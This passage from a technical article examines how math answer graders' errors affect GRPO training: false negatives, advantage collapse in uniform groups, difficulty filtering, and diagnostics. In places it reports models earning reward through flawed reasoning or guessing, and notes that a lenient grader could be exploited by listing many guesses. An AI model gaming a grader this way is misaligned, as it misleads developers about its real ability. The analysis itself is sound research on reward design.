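| DAPO: "Answer:" line, string comparison | 18.55% | 5.00% | 2.92% |
| The same, but reads a box if there is no such line | 78.15% | 73.33% | 65.42% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 75.83% | 66.67% |

On MATH-500, reading the boxed answer added 59.60 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.20. The post attributes the first gain to extraction and the second to symbolic equivalence. On the AIME, where every answer is an integer, switching to Math-Verify added only 2.50 and 1.25 points. The points lost to failed extraction depend mainly on whether the model uses the format the grader expects, while those lost to missed equivalence depend on the kinds of answers the questions have.

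Math-Verify replaces the extraction code as well as the comparison, so some of the 18.20 points may come from extracting different answers rather than comparing them more leniently. Some of the newly accepted answers may also be wrong. One of the post's examples is x² − 2x + 1 for the reference (x − 1)², which would be wrong if the question asked for a factorisation.

After Qwen3-8B was trained to write shorter solutions, its MATH-500 score rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under DAPO's grader but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. Many of the new responses ended with an unboxed answer, such as "Answer: north", which DAPO's grader can read but Math-Verify's default extraction misses. Neither grader is therefore stricter in every case. Boxing such answers and running Math-Verify again recovered 129 of 4,000 responses, or 3.23 points of the 3.35-point decline.

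### Comparing the percentages

The 79.9% from Xin, the 93% from Huang and colleagues and the 96.35% on MATH-500 all concern Math-Verify, but they are percentages of different things. Xin's figure is a percentage of constructed rewrites, Huang and colleagues' is a percentage of the correct answers a model produced, and the MATH-500 figure is a percentage of all of a model's outputs, right or wrong.

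To turn Xin's results into a recall for a particular model, one would need to know how often the model writes each kind of answer:

recall = Σ wᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the grader's rejection rate for correct answers of kind i, and wᵢ is the share of the model's correct answers that are of that kind. Xin measured the rejection rates, but the shares depend on the model, the prompt and the questions. Suppose that 2% of a model's correct answers have the kind of spacing or punctuation that Xin tested, and that the grader rejects 37.2% of those and accepts all the others. It would then reject only about 0.7% of the model's correct answers. If half of the correct answers were of that kind, it would reject 18.6%.

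The formula does not guarantee that the audit's rates are a lower bound on the false negative rate for real outputs, although Xin describes them as one. In fact, Math-Verify accepted a larger share of the correct answers in Huang and colleagues' test than of Xin's rewrites.

A benchmark score also depends on how often the model is right. If p is its true accuracy,

score = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

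If the grader has no false positives, a score of 78.15% could come from a model with that accuracy and a perfect grader, or from a model that is right 96.35% of the time and a grader with a recall of 81%. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite uses another denominator, the responses that a grader had rejected. Of 226,000 such responses, 38.5% were correct.

### What strict graders wrongly accept

A grader with precision above 99% can still make a rare error every time the same conditions arise. For example, a relative tolerance can accept answers that are off by one. Xin tested 1,287 such answers, and the cascade rejected all 1,081 with a reference below 10,000 and accepted the other 206. Its false positive rate was 16% overall, but either 0% or 100% on any single question. The other three graders rejected all 1,287.

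Even a grader that is strict about value needs a rule for which answer to read when a response gives more than one. If the reference is 15 and a response boxes 12 and later 15, a grader that reads the last box accepts it. This is sensible if the model was correcting a mistake, but it may have been offering two candidates. A grader that accepted any matching box would be easier to exploit, since a model could list many guesses. However, reading only one box causes false negatives when a question has several solutions. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a response put two correct lists in separate boxes, and verl's string grader rejected it while the Math-Verify wrapper accepted it.

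Exact match also accepts lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight random guesses is right about 90% of the time. On the AIME, a uniform guess among the integers from 0 to 999 would almost never be right, but language models can guess much better than that. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a model answer competition questions without showing any reasoning and searched for its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark.

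A model can also search for candidate answers and check them instead of deriving the answer as intended. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a guess that passes the model's own check can earn the full reward and giving up earns nothing. The paper leaves a controlled training experiment to future work.

Even a grader that compares answers perfectly makes many errors if the goal is to reward sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with final-answer rewards and examined responses that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They sorted 131 flaws into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, in which an invalid method happens to give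 the right answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4.

Another 21 were what the paper calls "miracle steps", in which the correct expression appears suddenly after invalid or unrelated work. The model's 64 direct answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with these steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had memorised some of the answers before training on the task. The result is consistent with memorisation, but the probe cannot show where the model learned an answer.

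Repeated sampling widens the gap between right answers and sound solutions. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 question, the same model reached the correct final answer at least once on about 58% of questions, but produced a correct answer with valid reasoning on only 26.7%. Stronger models from 2025 also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because all of the smaller model's correct answers had rested on flawed reasoning, GPT-5 had 4 false positives out of 29 and OpenAI's o4-mini had 12 out of 25. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates are not suitable estimates for ordinary questions.

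The number of solutions judged flawed also depends on how strict the reader is. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked human annotators to look for missing steps and for logical, calculation and conceptual errors, but let them ignore minor errors that did not affect the final answer. The study relied on people because the models it tested, including GPT-4o, did poorly at finding the flaws. Mang and colleagues counted 15 errors that had no effect on the answer.

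### Wrong reference answers

A dataset can also contain wrong reference answers. If the correct answer is 15 but the dataset stores 12, a grader that compares answers correctly will reject 15 and accept 12, so both rewards will be wrong. Fixing this requires correcting the dataset rather than changing how the grader compares answers.

Neither Xin's audit nor the test by Huang and colleagues can detect incorrect reference answers. Xin's audit checks whether a grader recognises rewrites of the reference, even if the reference is wrong. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o judged each response against the reference and did not solve the question independently. Their precision figure therefore shows how often accepted answers agree with the references, but does not measure how many references are correct.

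A grader can also reject correct answers because the reference is incomplete, for example when it lists only one of two valid solutions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately wrong references, and 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. Some had been rejected because the original reference was incomplete, and others because the equivalence check had missed a match. A developer can separate these cases by checking whether the rejected answer is mathematically equal to the reference. If it is, the grader is at fault; otherwise, someone has to solve the problem again to find out whether the rejected answer is correct.

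## Why a group of wrong answers gives no gradient

In GRPO, a rejected response gets a negative advantage only if the grader accepts another response to the same question. If the grader rejects every response in a group, the algorithm makes none of them less likely. Papers call this failure advantage collapse, gradient starvation or zero-variance collapse. It affects every uniform group, in which all responses receive the same reward. A uniform group whose rewards are all 0 is a zero-reward group, and a group with differing rewards is a mixed group.

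### From equal rewards to a zero update

Call the direction that makes response i more probable its score vector, sᵢ. (It is the gradient of the logarithm of the response's probability.) The part of the update that comes from the rewards is then

g = (A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A_G s_G) / G

Suppose that all G responses receive the same reward c.

1. The mean reward is c.
2. Every centred reward, rᵢ − mean, is c − c = 0.
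3. Every advantage is a centred reward divided by a common scale, so it is 0.
4. Every term Aᵢsᵢ is 0, and so is g, whatever the responses contain.

The third step needs some care because the scale, the standard deviation, is also 0 when the rewards are equal. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes the resulting advantage as an indeterminate 0/0. Implementations avoid 0/0 in several ways, all of which give an advantage of 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant ε to the denominator, which gives (c − c)/(0 + ε) = 0. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides by the standard deviation or ε, whichever is larger. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to 0 by convention, and the code in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* skips the division for these groups. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes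 a setting that turns the division off for all groups.

The limit on how much one update can gain makes no difference either, because it restricts a factor that multiplies the advantage, and the product is still 0 when the advantage is 0.

Changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1, or to any other shared penalty, does not help, because the derivation holds for every value of c.

A group of wrong answers does produce a gradient if the grader gives them different rewards. TorchRL's grader, for example, gives a wrong answer 0.1 instead of 0 if it uses the required tags. If four of eight wrong responses use the tags, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be just as large if four of the eight answers were correct, but here the update reinforces only the use of tags.

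A uniform group can still change the model if training uses a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, because the penalty's gradient does not depend on the rewards. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *EP-GRPO* that this penalty is all that guides the model on uniform groups. It pulls the probabilities of the sampled tokens back towards those of the reference copy, so the model learns nothing new about the question from it. Both He and colleagues and Tan and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, which removes this effect.

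One training step usually covers many questions, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so mixed groups for other questions can change how it answers this one. Aphale and Liu (2026) point to two further influences in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, a study of programming tasks. Momentum carries part of earlier updates into the current one, and weight decay steadily shrinks the parameters.

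### The size of the update in a mixed group

For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick derive a simple formula for the update. Let the grader accept k of the G responses, with k between 1 and G − 1, and let σ = √(k(G − k))/G be the standard deviation of the rewards. Each accepted response then has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), and each rejected response has −k/(Gσ). Write s̄₊ for the average score vector of the accepted responses and s̄₋ for that of the rejected ones. Grouping the terms of g gives

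g = [k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · s̄₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · s̄₋] / G

g = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The last line follows because k(G − k)/G² is σ². The update moves the model towards the accepted responses and away from the rejected ones, and σ sets how strongly. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, has σ² in place of σ. For groups of eight, the multipliers are:

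| Accepted out of 8 | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Under GRPO, the first accepted response matters far more than the next few. It raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.331, about two thirds of the maximum, while going from three accepted responses to four adds only 0.016. If the grader accepts just one response in a group, rejecting that one too would keep the question from contributing to the update.

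Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, but the size also depends on the distance between s̄₊ and s̄₋. The formula describes the first update after sampling, before the limit on update size has any effect, and leaves out the drift penalty.

### How often groups are uniform

If a question has pass rate p and the model's G responses are independent, the grader accepts all of them with probability p^G and rejects all of them with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a uniform group is therefore

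p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For hard questions, almost all of this comes from the second term. At a pass rate of 0.05, the chance that all eight responses are accepted is about 4 in 100 billion, while the chance that all eight are rejected is 0.66. Larger groups make an all-wrong result less likely:

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
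| 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.03 | less than 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.004 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

Aphale and Liu calculate the pass rate below which more than half of a question's groups are uniform, meaning that every answer in the group gets the same reward. This threshold is 0.159 for groups of 4, 0.083 for 8, 0.042 for 16 and 0.021 for 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold but doubles the number of answers to sample. If the pass rate is exactly 0, every group is uniform regardless of its size.

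These formulas apply to one question at a time. Putting the average pass rate of a whole dataset into them gives too low an estimate unless all the questions are equally hard. Suppose that half the questions have a pass rate of 0.05 and the other half 0.95. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives 0.8% as the share of groups of eight that will be uniform. The true share is 66%, because both kinds of question produce uniform groups at that rate.

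This is a case of Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The function p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex because its second derivative,

G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)],

is never negative. It is highest at pass rates of 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle, so spreading the questions towards the two ends raises the share of uniform groups even if the average stays the same.

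Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, apply this argument to Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. The model's average pass rate was 0.325, for which the formula predicts that 56% of groups of two will be uniform. With a separate pass rate for each question, the predicted share is 90%. The researchers estimated a pass rate of 0 for 57.5% of the questions and 1 for 22.5%. An estimate based on only a few responses is often exactly 0 or 1 when the real pass rate lies in between, so the true share of uniform groups may be lower than 90%.

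Aphale and Liu use average pass rates to predict the share of groups in which every answer is wrong. For one of their models, averages of 35% to 41% give predicted shares of 1.5% to 3.2% for groups of eight. By Jensen's inequality, these are lower bounds, so the real shares could be much higher.

Bay and Yearick avoid the problem by using a separate pass rate for each of 215,608 questions in Big-Math, estimated from 64 responses by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculate that 59% of groups would be uniform at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded responses gave 43%, close to the calculated 44%.

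They also conclude that 11.2% of the questions would give uniform groups at any size, because the model had solved them either 0 or 64 times out of 64. That figure is probably too high. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, but a large enough group would include a correct answer.

### Shares measured during training

Several teams have recorded the share of uniform groups in actual training runs:

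| Study | Model and questions | G | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K | 4 | 69% |
| He and colleagues | Six Qwen2.5 models on 500 MATH questions | 8 | 28% to 45% |
| Yu and colleagues | A GRPO run on MATH | 8 | 54% early, 62% late |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions | 8 | about 40%, rising to 69% |

Nie and colleagues' figure comes from 800 groups in a single run. The grader rejected every response in 54.75% of the groups and accepted every response in 14.5%. However, the model may have been able to solve the questions in many of the all-wrong groups. Training cut responses off at 256 tokens. The untrained model scored only 25.5% on the test set when it always chose the most probable token, but it averaged 81.4% on 200 GSM8K questions with random sampling and a limit of 512 tokens. Some of the rejected responses were probably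 unfinished or had an answer that the grader could not find.

In He and colleagues' experiments, the share of uniform groups was highest for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and lowest for the largest, with 14 billion. For one model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. Uniform groups were least common for questions of intermediate difficulty.

Across 245 runs, the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. The runs differed in model size, question difficulty and group size. A weak model given hard questions would have both more uniform groups and lower final accuracy, so the correlation does not show how much of the difference in accuracy the uniform groups caused.

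Tan and colleagues removed the questions that a reference model never solved before training. The share of groups that were either all correct or all wrong still rose from 40% to 69%, which they attribute to more groups becoming all correct as the model improved. But all-correct groups cannot account for all of the 69%, because the average training reward levelled off between 0.55 and 0.62. If the other 31% of groups were mixed, each with at least one accepted response in eight, then at most 58% of groups were all correct and at least 11% were all wrong.

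Their model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0% by step 1,090. The loss of signal is a plausible reason for the plateau, but it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell.

The share of uniform groups is not always high. In the runs that *Predictable GRPO* reports, almost every question gave a mixed group early in training. Uniform groups became more common later, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

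### What the baseline discards

Eight rejections are still evidence that the question is hard for the model, and they identify eight responses that did not work. The gradient is zero because of the baseline, the number that GRPO subtracts from each reward.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from older methods that allow many different baselines. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so their changes must cancel, and the average score vector over the model's own responses is zero. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged and affects only how much the update varies from one sample to the next.

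With a fixed baseline of 1/2, every response in an all-wrong group would get a weight of −1/2, and the update would make all eight less likely. PPO's baseline is a learned prediction of the reward. If it predicted 0.3 for the question, the weights would be about −0.3, and they would shrink towards 0 as the network learned to predict a reward of 0. Using the mean reward of only the other responses in the group as the baseline would still give weights of zero, because Bay and Yearick show that this multiplies every centred reward by G/(G − 1).

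The fact that the average score vector is zero also shows how much a group of wrong answers can teach. Let u₊ be the expected score vector of an accepted response and u₋ that of a rejected one. Then pu₊ + (1 − p)u₋ = 0, and so

−u₋ = p/(1 − p) · u₊.

Moving away from rejected responses therefore moves the model towards accepted ones on average, but only weakly when the question is hard. At a pass rate of 0.05, the average push is one nineteenth as strong as the push from reinforcing an accepted response with the same weight. At a pass rate of 0, it is zero. Nie and colleagues prove that, with a fixed baseline, the expected update from all-wrong groups raises the chance that at least one of G responses succeeds. The update from any single group is much noisier, because it pushes the model away from eight particular responses, including any sound reasoning they contain.

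If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the zero gradients from uniform groups do not bias its expected update. That update is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient of the pass rate, because the mixed groups make up for the uniform ones. But mixed groups can be very rare. If a run visits a question eight times, sampling eight answers each time, and the pass rate stays at 0.1%, the chance of even one mixed group is about 6%.

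### All-correct groups

The same derivation applies when every reward is 1. A question with a pass rate of 0.95 gives an all-correct group of eight 66% of the time, as often as a question with a pass rate of 0.05 gives an all-wrong one. Losing the gradient matters less for the easier question, because the model already earns the reward on almost every attempt and has far less room to improve. DAPO discards both kinds of group and samples more questions until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers.

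Responses in an all-correct group can still differ in important ways. For example, one may be a lucky guess and another a careful derivation. GRPO reinforces neither of them in such a group, although it would reinforce both equally in a group that also contained wrong answers.

Training software often records the share of groups in which every answer receives the same reward. The toolkit swift logs it as `frac_reward_zero_std`, and verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide to training diffusion models with the same kind of algorithm, treats a share that stays above 0.5 as a warning sign. These measures count all-wrong and all-correct groups together, so a developer also needs the average reward of these groups to tell whether the questions are too hard or too easy. But a high share of all-wrong groups may mean that the model cannot solve the questions or that the grader is rejecting correct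 answers.

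## How a strict grader adds zero-reward groups

When a grader rejects correct answers, it lowers the pass rate that the algorithm sees. Let p be the true pass rate of a question and f the probability that the grader rejects a correct answer to it. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, a response earns the reward with probability p(1 − f), and the chance of a zero-reward group rises from (1 − p)^G to

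(1 − p(1 − f))^G.

For a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time, with groups of eight, this gives:

| f | Measured pass rate | Chance of a zero-reward group | Share of these groups containing a correct answer | Group size that would restore the first row's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 29% | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 79% | about 18 |
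| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 93% | about 94 |

At f = 0.5, the grader rejects all eight responses in 27% of groups, although the model gets all eight wrong in only 6%. About four in five zero-reward groups therefore contain a correct answer. Larger groups could offset the errors, but at f = 0.9 they would need nearly twelve times as many responses.

The rule-based graders that Huang and colleagues tested rejected between 7% and 14% of the strongest model's correct answers on average. If such errors are spread evenly over the questions, an error rate of f = 0.1 raises the chance of a zero-reward group by only about two percentage points.

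On easy questions, false negatives instead reduce the number of uniform groups. With a true pass rate of 0.95, raising the false-negative rate f from 0 to 0.1 lowers the chance that the grader accepts all eight responses from 0.66 to 0.29. Many groups that would have been uniform now produce a gradient, and when all eight answers are correct, that gradient comes entirely from grading errors. A stricter grader can therefore reduce the total share of uniform groups while making the rewards less accurate.

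### When the errors share a cause

The formula assumes that rejections are independent, but eight responses from one model to one prompt often use the same notation, so the grader tends to accept or reject the correct ones together. If the reference is in a form that the model never writes, and the grader cannot match the two forms, f is 1 for that question. The measured pass rate is then 0, and every response gets zero reward whether the group has 8 responses or 64.

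An average error rate can hide how many groups receive no reward, because that number also depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose every question has a true pass rate of 0.3 and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers overall. If it rejects 10% of correct answers on each question, 8% of groups of eight receive no reward. If it rejects every correct answer on one question in ten and none on the rest, 15% of groups receive no reward. Increasing the group size to 64 would almost eliminate zero-reward groups in the first case, but in the second, 10% of groups would still receive no reward.

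One group of eight responses illustrates the effect on the advantages. The reference answer is [2, 5), the interval from 2 up to but not including 5, and three of the responses are correct.

| Response | Correct grading | Strict grading, all three write 2 ≤ x < 5 | Strict grading, one of the three writes [2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, written [2, 5) | +1.29 | none in the group | +2.65 |
| Correct, written 2 ≤ x < 5 | +1.29 | 0 | −0.38 |
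| Wrong | −0.77 | 0 | −0.38 |

If all three correct responses write the inequality, the strict grader produces a zero-reward group and the model learns nothing from them. If one of them writes the interval instead, it gets a large positive advantage, and the other two get the same negative advantage as the five wrong answers. Math-Verify's default settings would give the same rewards here, because their rule for inequalities is one-sided.

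The misdirected update is still partly useful. If the three correct solutions use the same reasoning, the weights on that reasoning add up to 2.65 − 0.38 − 0.38, or 1.89. Correct grading would give 3.87, so the shared reasoning gets about half the reinforcement it should.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B to questions from MATH, GSM8K and a harder collection called DeepMath-103K. The measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if errors are no more alike within a group than between groups and 1 if all the responses in a group always share the same outcome. It came to 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. By a standard formula from survey sampling, a group of eight then carries as much information about the error rate as

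8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.70

independent responses. The correlation was about 0.66 for intervals and tuples, 0.69 for roots and 0.47 for fractions, but close to 0 for answers with units written as text. Intervals and tuples were rare, with 147 groups, or 0.6% of the total.

The 0.53 does not measure how much of the clustering comes from notation. Xin points out that pooling easy and hard questions can produce a correlation even if the errors on each question are independent. The calculation also used only the graders' verdicts, without independent labels of which responses were correct. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size among the unexplored questions.

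Xin also computed the advantages that four rule-based graders would have given the same responses. Exact string comparison gave every response in a group the same reward in 67.0% of groups, compared with 64.8% for each of the three looser graders. Average rewards imply that exact comparison and the loosest grader disagreed on at least 1.6% of responses, but they gave advantages of opposite sign to only 0.18%. These reversals appeared in 0.83% of groups. In this collection, strict grading removed a group's training signal more often than it reversed the sign of an advantage, but it did neither very often. Comparing rule-based graders cannot reveal correct answers that all of them reject.

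### Rejections that a second reader overturns

*TinyV* used language models to look for correct answers that a grader had rejected. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of more than 250,000 Big-Math questions four times. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based grader that recognises some equivalent LaTeX expressions, and kept the 226,000 that had a boxed answer but failed. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini then checked each rejected answer against the question and the reference answer. The researchers counted a rejection as a false negative only when both models judged the answer correct.

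By this count, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The rejected responses came from 95,000 questions, and 40,000 of those questions had at least one correct response that was rejected. The researchers checked 200 of the supposed false negatives by hand and found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although *TinyV*'s abstract describes it as over 38% of model-generated responses. The 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of the more than one million responses the model produced. The false negative rate must therefore be much lower than 38.5%, unless most of the other responses were wrong or left out the box.

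*TinyV* sorts the causes into seven types. Differences in language were the most common, followed by formatting and then notation.

| Type | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
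| Symbols | P(x) | p(x) |

Some of these false negatives are open to dispute. The value 85.71 only approximates 600/7, and in another example 1.3% counts as correct for 1.27%. The judges were asked whether an answer was "essentially correct", so requiring exact values would yield fewer false negatives. On the other hand, the count excludes responses without a box and correct answers that only one of the judges recognised.

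To measure the effect on groups during training, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult Big-Math questions, using groups of eight and rewards from Prime Verifier. The two judges then re-examined the recorded responses. Early in the Qwen2.5-7B run, Prime Verifier rejected all eight responses to 50% of the questions, but the judges rejected all eight for only 35%. Three in ten of the zero-reward groups therefore contained an answer that the judges considered correct.

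The 15-point gap is far larger than the 2.2 points between Xin's strictest and looser graders. Judges can recognise correct answers that every rule misses, and the two comparisons used different questions. *TinyV* selected questions with low measured pass rates (at most 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and one accepted response in four for the DeepSeek model). False rejections lower the measured pass rate, so this selection favours misgraded questions. The gap is probably smaller on an ordinary training set.

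*TinyV* reports that the gap in the share of mixed groups narrowed later in training, but the grader kept making mistakes. False negatives still accounted for about 20% of all responses on average, and the share of questions that had met at least one kept growing, reaching 50.5% for the mathematical model and 46.7% for the general one. The gap can shrink simply because the model improves. When the model answers a question correctly in all eight attempts, the group is uniform under the judges' verdicts, but a few false rejections keep it mixed under the rule. *TinyV* also proves a theorem about slower learning and proposes a small model as a second grader, but the measurements don't depend on either.

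### What difficulty filters discard

Many developers remove questions with a measured pass rate of 0 before training, because these produce no gradient. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) samples 16 responses to each question, keeps only questions with 1 to 15 correct responses, and classifies questions with no correct responses as too difficult. If the grader rejects three quarters of correct answers, a question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time has a pass rate of 5%, and 16 attempts can easily include none that the grader accepts.

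Other developers discard questions on which every response scores zero. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) removes questions that a strong model always fails, on the grounds that they are often ambiguous, wrongly labelled or unsuitable for training. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) drops questions on which all eight responses fail, citing false negatives as one reason. Both filters save computation on questions without a usable reward, but they also remove questions that the model can already answer and that need only a better grader or a rewritten reference.

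A stronger model can recover training questions that were too hard for a weaker one. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, first filtered problems by sampling 16 solutions to each from Mistral Large 2. It then trained a stronger model by reinforcement learning and used that model to reassess the whole original set, which recovered hard problems the first model could not solve. The filtering, which also removed easy problems, reduced the set from 501,000 problems to 38,000. However, even a stronger model earns no reward on a question if the grader cannot match correct answers to the reference.

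As a model improves, a pass rate of 0 becomes more likely to be a grading error. Suppose that on 50 of 1,000 questions, the grader can never match the model's notation to the reference answer. A model that can solve 600 of the questions, including 30 of those 50, would get a pass rate of 0 on 430, of which 30 (7%) are misgraded. A model that can solve 900, including 45 of the 50, would get 0 on only 145, of which 45 (31%) are misgraded.

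The best measurement of this effect comes from programming, where hidden tests take the place of the reference answer. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks. Language models wrote alternative fixes that followed the task description, and the researchers recorded an error only if the tests rejected one of these fixes when run. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes for 74% of the tasks that the model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

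Difficulty was not the whole explanation. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the task descriptions, the model solved the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the count from zero to seven. The 74% is not an estimate for mathematics, because hidden tests can require particular function names or wording. Still, a grader that requires a notation the problem never specified is similar to a test that requires a warning message the task description never mentioned.

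Filtering by pass rate, which dropped the tasks that the model never solved, removed 40% of the tasks with faulty tests, but these had supplied only 4% of the mixed groups on faulty tasks. The filter kept the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, and these made up about a fifth of all mixed groups with or without it. In one group of eight, every response added the warning that the task asked for. Two passed because they reproduced the original project's sentence, and four failed only because they worded the warning differently.

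Over three runs each, training on the filtered tasks produced no larger an average gain than training on the original tasks, while training on audited tasks did better than both. Zhang and colleagues cannot say how much of that improvement came from removing faulty tests and how much came from including hard tasks on which the model could earn a reward.

A filter also changes which kinds of answers remain in the training set. *TinyV* used Prime Verifier to compare training on its Big-Math questions with training on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly easy to check. On a test set of 250 questions with hard-to-grade answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.6% after the Big-Math training and 53.0% after the DeepScaleR training. This comparison is only suggestive, because half of the test questions came from Big-Math and the two training sets differed in other ways.

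### Telling hard questions from misgraded ones

A developer can investigate a pass rate of 0 without training anything, provided the software has kept the responses.

1. Inspect what the grader extracted. A response that ran out of tokens or has no readable answer is evidence about length limits or formatting, and says little about difficulty.
2. Put the reference answer into the format that the prompt requests and grade it against itself. If it fails, the grader or the stored reference needs repair.
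3. Grade the stored responses again with other programs. For *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), researchers did this with several mathematics graders and counted the questions at each level from zero to eight accepted responses. A question that moves up from zero under another grader deserves a closer look.
4. Show the question, the reference and the rejected answers to two model judges, as *TinyV* did, and have a person check a sample of the answers they would accept. If an accepted answer really does satisfy the question, the question was misgraded.
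5. If no rejected answer matches, ask a stronger model to solve the question several times, and let a judge compare its answers with the reference. If it reaches the reference, the question was probably too hard for the first model. If it keeps reaching a different answer, the reference may be wrong.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) used a version of the last step to check its answer keys. GPT-OSS-120B attempted each question once, and a second model confirmed that the answer matched the key for about 80% of the dataset. Four more attempts at the remaining questions confirmed another 8%. The other 12% could have had wrong keys or been too hard for the solver, so failing this check does not prove that a key is wrong.

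Agreement among the rejected answers is a warning sign that is easier to check. Eight different answers suggest that the model is guessing, while eight identical answers suggest either that the question was misgraded or that the model makes a consistent mistake. Agreement alone isn't enough to tell which, because a model's most common answer can be wrong. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

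The fourth step is also worth applying to rejected answers in mixed groups. In the interval example, a single response written as [2, 5) gives the question a measured pass rate of one in eight, so all of these filters would keep it, even though two correct answers are still marked wrong.

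## What the model learns about the form of its answers

When a grader accepts only some ways of writing a correct answer, the reward depends on the answer's form as well as its correctness. Suppose a model's answer is correct and in an accepted form with probability 0.2, correct but in a rejected form with probability 0.3, and wrong with probability 0.5. In a group of ten responses with these proportions, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4.

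| Response | Number out of 10 | Advantage | Advantage if the grader accepted both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted form | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| Correct, rejected form | 3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Wrong | 5 | −0.5 | −1 |

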